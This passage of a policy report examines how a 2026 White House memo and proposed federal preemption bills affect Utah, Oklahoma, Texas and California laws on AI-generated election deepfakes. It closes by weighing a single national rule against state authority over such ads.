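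On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The request came too late to save HB 286. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the memo had created enough confusion to kill the bill. The timing supports her account, since the bill had moved easily until the memo arrived. Axios reported that by April the White House was also pressing legislators in other Republican-led states.

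Utah's legislators kept pursuing deepfake regulation after the memo. Less than two weeks later, the Senate unanimously passed a bill by Cullimore himself, clarifying that defamation law applies to AI-generated content. The House also unanimously approved a bill on AI-generated intimate images. Fiefia's career continued after the dispute, and he is due to join the state Senate in January.

Utah's Republican leaders generally object to states regulating how companies develop AI, but accept some rules on how people use it. Before the order, Gov. Spencer Cox had argued that states should protect children from AI's harms. Sen. Heidi Balderree proposed her ban on election deepfakes six months after the memo.

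Oklahoma officials also acted as if the order left election rules to them. About six months after Trump signed the order, Gov. Kevin Stitt called for a law against deceptive AI political content, and the Ethics Commission began work on its labeling rule.

### The proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. The bill would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). That wording should leave election deepfake laws in place, because they regulate how people use AI,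 not how companies develop it. An AI safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

Senate negotiators were working on their own draft by September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that it would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Its effect on elections would depend on how the final text defined a state AI law. If the definition covered any law that singles out AI, it would include Utah's disclosure law and California's AB 2355. It probably wouldn't include the Texas ban, which applies to fake videos however they are made. States that want their election rules to survive federal preemption therefore have another reason to write rules that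 apply regardless of the technology used.

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by then, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). As of early December, there was no sign that Congress had passed one preempting state AI laws. Like the AI Ads Act, any such bill will expire if it doesn't become law before this Congress ends.

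### One national rule or state authority

The order's main argument for a national standard is that 50 sets of rules are hard to follow, especially for start-ups. Some political advertisers have a similar problem. A group that backs candidates for governor in several states with the same AI-generated video may need one label in Utah, a different one in California, and none in a state without a law. In Texas it may have to withdraw the video for the last 30 days before the election. A single federal label would be cheaper to apply, and voters everywhere could learn to recognize it. A federal rule could also cover races for Congress, where state authority is doubtful.

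But this argument is weaker for campaigns than for AI companies. A developer sells the same model across the country, while a candidate for the Utah House campaigns in one district and follows one state's rules. Different state laws also let legislators compare results before deciding what label to require or how long before an election a rule should apply, whereas a mistake in a national rule would affect every race.

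Preempting state election laws would also do voters little good unless Congress replaced them with enforceable rules. A national rule that relied on the FEC would have had no civil enforcement throughout the 2026 campaign because the commission lacked a quorum, whereas state courts and agencies were available.

Congress could instead set the rules for federal races and leave the others to the states. That division would be easier to defend than a single rule for all elections, because the Constitution expressly lets Congress override state regulations on the "times, places and manner" of electing its own members but gives it no similar power over elections for governor or state legislature. To regulate ads in state and local races, Congress would probably have to rely on its power over interstate commerce, which would be easier to justify for an online ad that crosses state lines than for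 a flyer that a school board candidate prints and hands out in one town.
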